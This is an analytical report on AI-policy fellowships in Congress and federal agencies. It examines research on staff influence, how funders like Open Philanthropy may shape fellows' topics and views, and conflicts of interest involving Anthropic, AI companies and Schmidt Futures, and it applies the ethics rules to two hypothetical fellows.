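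Kao and Ji's results apply better to alumni whom Congress has hired than to current fellows, because their data come from the House payroll, which would not normally include fellows with outside salaries.

A staffer's effect may also depend on the member. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), a study of the House from 1994 to 2013, found that experienced staff helped mainly committee chairs and the newest members to advance their bills. New fellows often have no experience in Congress, so this finding too is more relevant to alumni who stay. In LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, a political scientist studied the effect of staff using the House's 1995 abolition of legislative service organisations, which had given groups of members shared staff. The leaders of these groups all lost their aides through the same decision,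 so it is less likely that the members who lost staff were simply the ones who were already struggling.

### What staff carry between offices

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, asked whether members who had employed the same aide became more alike. They studied the House from 1997 to 2010 with this model:

y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

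Here y is a member's score, either for effectiveness in advancing bills or for voting record. Wy is the average score of colleagues who have exchanged staff with the member. X covers other characteristics, such as party, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If ρ is above zero, members who share staff have more similar scores than their other characteristics would predict.

Almost every link consisted of one person, so ρ roughly indicates what a single aide carries from one office to another. Montgomery and Nyhan estimated ρ separately for senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, and for a larger group that also included policy staff. The larger group included people with the title of fellow.

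| Outcome | Staff who link the offices | Estimate of ρ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Senior | 0.043 | 0.010 to 0.096 |
| Effectiveness | Senior and policy | 0.013 | -0.015 to 0.037 |
| Voting record | Senior | -0.003 | -0.029 to 0.020 |
| Voting record | Senior and policy | 0.028 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| Effectiveness (check) | Lower-level | -0.016 | -0.070 to 0.027 |
| Effectiveness (check) | Senior staff who will move later | 0.027 | -0.033 to 0.071 |

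The largest estimate is small. When a member hires a chief of staff from a colleague who scored one point higher on effectiveness, the model predicts a rise of 0.043 points in the member's own score. The average score is about 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Party and district explain nearly all the variation in voting records, which leaves little for staff to affect.

The last two rows test whether members who were already alike hire the same people. The estimate for staff who have not yet moved should be zero, because they cannot have carried anything to their next office. It was 0.027, with a range that includes both zero and 0.043. Montgomery and Nyhan therefore warned against treating their results as entirely causal. Their method also assumes that an aide has a lasting effect on the old office, but Kao and Ji found no such effect on the number of bills. Both findings could be right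 if aides pass on contacts and ways of working that do not change how many bills an office writes.

Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy staff in Montgomery and Nyhan's data had worked for members of both parties. A fellowship that trains people together and then places them with both parties may therefore create contacts that ordinary careers on Capitol Hill rarely do. Those contacts could help a bipartisan bill advance, although neither study tested this.

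### Influence through advice

Staff can also affect policy through what they tell members of Congress about public opinion. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors and compares their estimates of local opinion on five issues with polling data. Of the staff who answered, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staff whose own opinions differed from their constituents' made larger errors, as did those with more contact with business and conservative groups.

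The survey also included a list experiment, which lets people admit to something embarrassing indirectly. Researchers show two groups the same list of statements, add a sensitive one to one group's list, and ask each person how many are true of them. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people the sensitive statement describes. By this method, about 45% of senior staff had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. Only 101 people took part, a response rate of 9.6%, so the true share could be quite different.

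If senior aides misjudge voters in this way on guns and climate, fellows could do the same on AI. A fellow who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely might overstate how much a senator's constituents worry about it, and one who thinks regulation is the greater danger might understate their worry. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure whether such errors changed any vote or bill.

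## Do funders shape what fellows think and work on?

Funder influence means any effect a funder has on who receives training, what they study or what they conclude, whether or not anyone intended it. A fellow who overstates or understates the danger of an AI catastrophe to a senator may have learned that view on a funded programme or held it for years before applying, and either could be a case of funder influence.

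Ruth, the hypothetical student, could have been influenced at several points without anyone telling her what to think. Her institute had money for a paper on tracing chips but perhaps none for one on biased hiring software. The people who chose her had their own idea of a promising applicant. She read the course's assigned readings, made friends among the other fellows, and knew that her mentor's good opinion would help with her next application.

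| Route | How it could work without instructions | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Money is available for some topics and not for others | Fellows change topic when the funder's priorities change, and similar researchers without the money do not |
| Selection | Advertising and admissions favour people who already share the funder's concerns | A record of what applicants and fellows believed before the programme began |
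| Teaching | Reading lists and speakers give some arguments more room | Syllabuses, and surveys of fellows and rejected finalists before and after |
| Contacts | Fellows find friends, mentors and employers in one circle | Changes of view that depend on which mentor a fellow happened to get |
| Renewal | Programmes and fellows avoid work that might cost them the next grant | Projects that people dropped or softened as a renewal approached |

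A survey of alumni cannot show whether a programme changed its fellows' views or selected people who already held them. If 70% of alumni consider catastrophe the most serious risk from AI, the programme may have convinced them, or they may have thought so when they arrived. Only a record of their earlier views could distinguish these explanations, and programmes rarely if ever publish one.

### Politico's accusation and Horizon's reply

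Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, accused the effective altruism movement of driving the research agenda in AI. Ten months later, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made a similar charge about Congress, describing a network funded by Open Philanthropy that was pushing policymakers to focus on long-term threats to human survival, possibly at the expense of present harms. Politico also reported the donors' financial ties to AI companies, which raise a separate question about conflicts of interest.

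The article's evidence is strongest on where fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two fellows. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that these offices consult. It had given CSET $97 million in two grants, and in 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive. A Senate aide might therefore hear the same concern from a fellow in the office and from the outside expert the fellow consulted.

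Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained why this might matter even if the concern was reasonable. He argued that Congress attends to a technology issue once and then moves on, so senators who spend that time on extinction will not get to bias or privacy. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Analysts probably can, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators, who have less time.

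Horizon has said in its defence that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their beliefs and lets hosts decide what fellows work on. Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows had published essays against burdensome regulation of AI. Horizon's hosts have included the conservative Heritage Foundation and RAND.

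Hosts' accounts mostly support Horizon on who sets the fellows' work. The House Science Committee said that its fellow advanced the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Other fellows worked on subjects far removed from extinction risk, such as the CHIPS and Science Act and the auditing of AI tools for equity. But hosts have reason to play down a fellow's influence, and the offices of Blumenthal and Senator Mike Rounds did not tell Politico what their fellows were doing.

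Controlling a fellow's tasks also does not mean controlling the fellow's assumptions. An aide briefing a senator on the risks of AI must decide which to put first and which to leave out, and a busy supervisor may not notice the choice. The dissenting essays show that Horizon admits people who disagree with its first funder, but there are too few essays to show how common such people are.

Researchers could test whether fellows divert offices' attention by comparing the AI bills, letters and hearing questions from each office before and after a fellow arrived, then doing the same for similar offices without one. If the critics are right, the offices with fellows would turn to catastrophic risks sooner and do less on bias and privacy. Politico did not make this comparison. Its reporting shows that one funder had paid for people in many important places, but not whether they changed what those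 places did.

### Which subjects get money

The best-documented way funders shape fellows' work is by choosing which subjects to fund, because they announce those choices. Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals excluded work that was unlikely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. Research fellows at an institute that depends on such a grant will work on those risks more often than they otherwise would, as the funder intends. The effect on placement fellows is weaker, because a Senate office can assign an expert on biological weapons to broadband policy.

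It is harder to tell whether money for one subject takes anything from another. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably would not have spent the same sums on the problem of biased hiring software, so other subjects are more likely to lose people than money. A student with a general interest in AI ethics may choose whichever subject has paid places. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute, made a similar complaint. He said that nonprofits tied to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much attention that took up. Horizon spent about half that in 2024 on fellowships in agencies and think tanks as well as Congress, so his figure looks high unless it includes other programmes.

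Published research has moved in the direction critics describe. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by main subject. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

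Part of the gap between 11% and 78% follows from the definitions, because Silva defined ethics papers as those about harms to people and groups. The definitions do not explain the growth of safety research. But Silva did not measure funding, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, in the middle of the period, gave researchers reasons besides funding to take up safety.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* analysed grants and publications and found that funding and research attention rarely coincide. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This is evidence against the idea that grants decide what the field studies, although AI companies pay for much of this work through salaries, which a count of grants would miss. In governance, funding outpaced publications. Papers may follow some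 years later, or donors may have been paying for placements and events that do not produce papers. The analysis also found that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. A single donor now has less control over the field as a whole, though most of the best-known training programmes still depend on private money.

### Who applies and who gets in

Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022, when the fellowship was still its own project, that applicants could include people who shared its concern with global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The wording would still have encouraged readers who worried about catastrophic risk to apply. Politico found that Horizon had since dropped the wording from its own description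 of the programme.

A programme can end up with a skewed cohort without screening anyone for their beliefs. Suppose one in ten eligible technologists considers catastrophe the most serious risk from AI, and these people are five times as likely as the others to apply because they read the websites where the programme advertises. They would make up about 36% of applicants. Selectors who ignored beliefs would then admit 12 or 13 of them to a cohort of 35, compared with three or four if everyone had been equally likely to apply. These numbers are invented, but Horizon could get real ones by surveying applicants anonymously about where they heard of the fellowship and what they think about AI.

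Coefficient Giving is open about wanting to change people's careers. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of talented people who work on preventing global catastrophes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a member of the team, describes the team's 2023 survey of 329 people who already worked on such risks or seemed likely to. Asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, with no suggested answers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, by 20%.

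The funder chose these respondents from among people its programmes could plausibly have succeeded with, so students who attended a campus group and lost interest, or found it off-putting, are largely missing. Respondents may also misremember what influenced them. One grantmaker whom Asya quotes credited a career grant and a GovAI fellowship with speeding up their career, but would probably have reached AI governance anyway. Even heavily discounted for these problems, the survey is the best evidence that funded programmes influence which problem people choose to work on. It did not measure whether the programmes changed anyone's opinions about AI policy.

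Asya describes how Catherine went through much of the pipeline. Catherine found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and argued about AI safety with friends there. Someone in the group suggested the ERA fellowship. Catherine then did GovAI's fellowship and applied for a job at Open Philanthropy.

The Harvard Salient, a conservative student paper, takes a much harsher view of campus recruitment. It reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for paid organisers to build rapport with students and find professors friendly to the movement. It also alleges that the groups help only students who profess complete loyalty. A leader of NEST, which supports the Harvard group, replied that students choose their own officers, programmes and positions. Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the group, knew of no ideological test for its fellowships,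 though he takes no part in its decisions. The advertisement is good evidence that recruitment is organised. To support the allegation about loyalty, the paper would need cases of students the groups turned away for disagreeing.

### What fellows read and whom they meet

The main academic study of this circle is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, and looked at whom it was paying. The study then examines four places where the community develops its ideas and passes them on:

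- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities sustain one another. For example, a forecast that very powerful AI is near can make a career in safety seem urgent, and a career adviser can then direct the newcomer to a research programme whose papers appear on the same forums. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models. The student later realises that the community that influenced these choices is also influencing how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

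According to Ahmed, recruits came mainly from computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they read the same few books. Coefficient Giving's own stories support her account. Asya profiles one person who received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and another who received Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, as a new student at Harvard.

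The study has no comparison group, which limits what it can show about influence. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out other communities, including AI ethics researchers, who are often the safety community's opponents. Economists and lawyers also share textbooks and meet at the same conferences, so a study of one community cannot establish that it is more closed than others. A description of the community's practices also cannot show how many people changed their minds. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday in which contributors reviewed one another's work, so it may have been reviewed less critically than usual. Ahmed has since interviewed people for a follow-up study, and was presenting preliminary findings when UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk by her.

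Other work suggests the network is less uniform than Deborah Raji indicated when she told Politico it was "so homogenous in their ideology". Taillandier (2025) found that effective altruists' ambitions to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expert communities were varied and contested. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with only 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected. Both findings are compatible with a funder having much influence over which subject people discuss but little over their conclusions.

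Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who liked the community but did not accept all its ideas. Friendship may gradually change their views, or it may let them stay and disagree. A programme could test this by randomly assigning fellows to mentors and asking about their views a year later.

Newcomers may meet fewer sceptics because the field developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. A very small pilot in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers some support. None of the ten alignment papers coded cited an independent check of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations.

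### Narrow methods

Funders may also affect how fellows do research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference that brings the two fields together. Respondents rated the usefulness of studies of people, such as user trials, and of methods without human participants, such as automated tests. For serious risks that already exist, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated studies of people 0.74 points higher. This gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, though the difference for governance researchers could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

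Bo and colleagues conclude that safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity". This is their judgement, since the survey measured researchers' preferences and not what fellowships teach. The judgement is plausible for technical programmes but less certain for a fellowship such as GovAI's, because the result was weaker for governance researchers.

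Their survey also suggests that narrow methods may result from a lack of time and money. Researchers in every discipline did fewer studies of people than they thought would be useful, and they rated these two constraints as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000, enough to use up an average grant from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

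Getting ethics approval and recruiting participants can take much of a three-month fellowship, so short programmes favour desk research and computer experiments. A funder that chose three months to save money would narrow its fellows' choice of methods even if it had no preference among them. Bo and colleagues add that technical wording in a call for proposals can discourage non-technical researchers from applying. Their examples are grants from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, so the effect is not limited to philanthropists. An interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen promising movement towards funding social research.

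### The next grant

Coefficient Giving's first grants last one or two years, so a new programme soon has to think about renewal. The programme's staff may drop an idea that they expect the funder to dislike, and the funder may never hear of it. This kind of influence is hard to document because the dropped ideas don't become papers.

Grantees deny that funders shape their work. RAND told Politico that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET said that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that it funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Grantees would have reason to say such things whether or not they were true. Outsiders can check only CSET's claim about its own researchers, by reading what they published.

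People who depend on a superior adjust how they present their work. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that they wanted to study social questions, but their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores. The student planned to include those questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This pressure came from a supervisor, but a fellow who hopes for a second grant is in a similar position. The example also suggests that pressure may change how people describe their work more than the work itself.

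Some recipients may know too little about a funder to try to please it. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that they regarded the money as just another grant. The professors could hardly have tailored their findings to the fund's philosophy if they had not looked into it, but the fund could still have affected the field by choosing which projects to support.

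The fund dissolved in 2022 when FTX went bankrupt, for reasons unrelated to its grantees' research, which offers a way to test this. Researchers could compare the topics its funded professors worked on before the grant and in the years after the collapse with those of similar professors who had applied and failed. If the funded professors returned to their old subjects, the money had probably paid for their time without changing their interests. If they kept working on AI safety, the grant may have changed their interests, or the fund may have picked people who were already committed. Their publications before the grant would help distinguish these two explanations.

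How much an organization depends on renewed funding also changes over time. Horizon risked far more by displeasing a donor in 2022, when one donor supplied almost all its income, than after it had built up reserves.

### Company money

The same routes of influence exist when a company provides the funding. Bo and colleagues cite Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies with tobacco companies as a threat to academic integrity. Both industries have a motive to influence research on whether their products cause harm. Counting the professors who take company money shows how many people a company could influence, but to show that it did influence them, researchers would need to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors on the same question. They would also need to account for companies choosing professors whose views they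 already like.

Bo and colleagues write that, until recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated on evaluating what AI systems can do and paid less attention to how people use them. They also cite a finding that industry papers receive more citations than academic ones. The extra citations could help companies set the agenda, but they could equally be the result of better data and more computing power. One of their interviewees, a policy manager at a nonprofit, objected that much of the evidence about AI models comes from companies with a business reason to make them look robust.

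Jenna Burrell and Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which Ahmed's paper appeared, say that critical work on the industry has trouble getting published. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had discouraged several of their contributors from writing about power, or had called their papers too negative about the computing community. The editors saw those reviews, so their account is stronger evidence than a general suspicion. But it gives only one side, and they had sought out papers that had not found a publisher. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that those who fund and build AI seek to sustain networks of power and wealth. Their theory addresses why companies would want influence, but not how much their grants achieve.

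Company fellowships can directly shape what fellows work on. Anthropic, for example, pays its Claude Corps fellows to help nonprofits use AI. It is unknown whether the fellowship changes their views on how governments should regulate Anthropic, but surveying fellows before and after the year could answer that.

### Programmes with declared politics

The name of the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship makes its political leaning clear. Colleagues and employers can allow for that leaning, but this does not reduce the programme's influence. The participants already work in government, so the fellowship cannot change who gets in, and any effect on their views must come from teaching and contacts. This makes it an unusually good case for surveying participants and rejected applicants at the start and end of the course.

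Conservatives also disagree about AI, so the label is less informative than it seems. Senator Josh Hawley backed licensing for AI developers, while David Sacks attacked the groups that campaign for tougher rules. A course for conservative staff could therefore strongly influence which conservative position they adopt. The foundation has also hosted Horizon fellows and run a workshop with Horizon, so the two organizations' participants are not entirely separate groups.

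Critics of catastrophic-risk funding also have sponsors with priorities. Silva wrote *Whose Safety?*, which argues that AI safety ignores harms to Black people, mainly during a research fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. The match between sponsor and subject is not evidence that anyone dictated the findings, because a researcher with that interest would naturally apply there and be an obvious choice. The same may be true of a Horizon fellow who worries about biological weapons.

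## What conflicts of interest arise, and what rules apply?

People have a conflict of interest when they must judge something on behalf of others and have a private reason to prefer one answer. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in every case the company brings, even if she rules fairly. Conflicts are easier to document than funder influence, because investments, board seats and marriages leave records, while outsiders can rarely prove that a funder affected fellows or their work.

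Ruth, the hypothetical student, could face three conflicts of interest in one placement. A donor who helps pay her salary may own part of an AI company that her office's bill would affect. Ruth may own shares in such a company herself, or hope to work there next year. The nonprofit that trained her may keep quiet about the donor's stake because it needs the donor's next grant. American law regulates officials' own shares fairly strictly, donors much less, and nonprofits' dependence on donors hardly at all.

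### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the safety and governance work with one other director. He expected to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems.

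Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI when it announced its grant to the organisation. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two organisations most worth getting close to, largely based on its technical advisers' views. It did not name the advisers it had relied on, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's researchers helped make the case for the grant.

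The conflict was one of loyalty. Before renewing the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk, and by then Karnofsky would have spent three years on the board sharing responsibility for the answer. Nobody at Open Philanthropy stood to make money from the grant itself, which bought no shares. The board seat lasted a few years, and its effect is unclear. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that it is hard to establish what difference a single director makes.

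### Stakes in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz has had a more ordinary financial conflict since 2021, when he took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. He also had business links to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023. Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. As a director, he still owed a duty to Anthropic while working for a funder of research and fellowships on governing such companies.

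Moskovitz promised that returns from the investment would "be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, he and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Longterm Wiki misread Horizon's figures for fellows, so the amount needs a better source. Such a transfer would stop the couple from spending the gains on themselves, but their philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. A policy that raised Anthropic's value by 10% would add $50 million to a $500 million stake, roughly ten times what Horizon spent in 2024.

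People disagree about whether the policies favoured by Open Philanthropy's grantees would help Anthropic. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller rivals alone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, which is some evidence that the company did not expect to profit from it. But whether Raji or Levine is right, an investor in Anthropic has a reason to care about the outcome, which is enough to create a conflict of interest.

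The GAIN AI Act is a simpler example. It would give American AI developers priority for the advanced chips they need, which would probably help their shareholders. But there is no evidence that the Horizon fellow whom Senator Jim Banks hosted, or any donor, acted for profit.

Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. He was still Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in October 2023, and AFP's November 2026 report in Khaleej Times describes him as an Anthropic employee. For a time, his household had a large stake in a company while his employer was paying people to work on how governments should regulate that company. Levine said it was misguided to think anyone at Open Philanthropy was "motivated by pecuniary interests." He may have been right, but a conflict of interest does not depend on motive. Keeping Karnofsky out of decisions that affected Anthropic would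 have been a better response than vouching for him.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had ties to several of the same organisations. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He also controlled the spending of RAND's 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy, and he had urged Congress to license AI developers. According to the Washington Examiner, he sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point. RAND said it had reviewed the trust seat for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". This would rule out personal profit, but he still had obligations to two organisations with an interest in the same laws.

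Such conflicts may become more common. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's staff are a likely source of large gifts. Their wealth depends heavily on the company's value, and therefore partly on how governments regulate it.

### Company money in Senate offices

AI companies have paid for congressional fellows more directly. In October 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI specialists in Senate offices. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon, a nonprofit that refuses corporate money itself. The hosts included Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds,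 who already had Horizon fellows, and the Senate Banking Committee.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI bills. He then wrote to friends who ran the companies. Mundie said he acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he did not act on its behalf.

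AAAS barred the companies from influencing who became a fellow or which office took them. Nvidia, for example, could not have sent a former employee to a committee considering chip exports. But AAAS had seldom run fellowships on a single issue, and it created this one at the suggestion of a man who advised two of the donors. Mundie defended the arrangement by saying that good policy needs advice from people who build the technology. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, compared it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

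Two other fellows had corporate sponsors in their titles. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation placed them with Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Bordelon that this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no influence over who the fellows were or where they worked.

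### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic company of former Google executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, noted that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Rachel Wallace, the science office's general counsel at the time, later filed a whistleblower complaint over the potential conflicts, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

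Drawing on Politico's reporting, Republican Senator Charles Grassley wrote in a letter to the office that Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through the Federation of American Scientists (Grassley, 2023). Schmidt Futures reportedly could not sponsor officials itself because it was a limited liability company, but the federation could do so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the federation's programme.

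In an August 2021 email, a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks at the science office as a fellow of the federation and then became the office's acting chief of staff. The email suggests that officials had matched a particular donor to a particular post, rather than putting Schmidt's money into a shared pot, where it would be hard to link to any one official. Grassley's letter asked for the agreements and correspondence that would show whether they had done so.

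### How the rules apply to two fellows

Maya and Daniel, two hypothetical fellows, left the same AI company last year and still own shares in it. A nonprofit pays them both, and one of its main donors has invested in the company. Maya works at the Bureau of Industry and Security on a rule that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Daniel works in a senator's personal office on a bill that would do the same.

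| Question | Maya, in an agency | Daniel, in a Senate office |
|---|---|---|
| May the nonprofit pay the salary? | Yes, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Yes, if the office reports it |
| Must the fellow give up the shares or the work? | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Probably not |
| Do the rules cover the nonprofit's own interests? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they cover the donor's stake in the company? | No | Unclear |

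Two sections of the federal criminal code apply to Maya's position. Section 209 forbids anyone but the government to pay executive branch employees for their official work. The exceptions in OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209* include contributions from state and local governments and certain benefits from a former employer. Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are not among them, but that act lets the sending organisation keep paying the worker.

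A cheque from the AI company to Maya would therefore be illegal, but the investor's general gift to her nonprofit is very unlikely to count as paying her. A gift to fund her post would be legally more doubtful, because section 209 also applies to anyone who "makes any contribution to" an official's salary. Evidence that a donor had paid for one named official, as the Aidinoff email suggests, would matter more than evidence of a large donation.

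Section 208 limits what Maya can work on. It bars executive branch officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, or an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. A rule on chip sales would probably qualify, since it affects an identifiable group of companies. Unless her shares fell under an exemption for small holdings in publicly traded companies, Maya would have to sell them, obtain a waiver or leave the rule to colleagues. If she began negotiating a return to the AI company near the end of her fellowship, she would also have to step aside from matters affecting it. The nonprofit is her employer too, so she could not help decide whether it received a government grant. Section 208 does not cover the donor's investment, because the donor is neither her employer nor her relative.

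Neither section applies to Daniel, because they do not cover people who work for Congress. The Senate Ethics Manual, as quoted in POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, bars fellows from working on issues related to "the interest of the individual company or industry providing such funding". Offices must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. If the AI company were paying Daniel, he could not work on the bill. The manual does not address money that passes from a company's investor through a nonprofit.

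The AAAS cohort is harder to reconcile with this rule. AI companies supplied about a third of the money, and the fellows' job was to advise on AI. AAAS could reply that the companies paid into a pool it controlled, so none of them paid a particular fellow. But the manual mentions the industry as well as the individual company, and funding from five AI companies looks much like funding from the industry. Bordelon reported no ruling by the Senate Ethics Committee.

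Daniel's shares are a smaller problem under the Senate's rules than they would be in an agency. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*, a guidance page archived in 2013, requires committee staff whose pay is above $25,000 for more than 90 days to sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions may directly affect, unless they get an exception. Daniel can keep his shares because he works for a senator, not a committee. The Senate's code of conduct also forbids staff to promote a bill whose main purpose is to enrich themselves or a small group, but that would not bar him from promoting a bill with a national security purpose.

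Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), fellows had to file a personal financial disclosure report only if they earned at least $132,552 that year. Horizon's regular fellows in the 2027 cohort will earn $130,000, which is just below even the 2021 threshold. Senior fellows, who will earn $190,000 or more, would have had to file.

Daniel's supervisor reports Daniel's outside pay on the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which includes the name and address of the organisation that sponsors him. The supervisor would list the nonprofit. Anyone who wanted to know about the investor would have to search tax returns, and would find nothing if the gift had come through a donor-advised fund.

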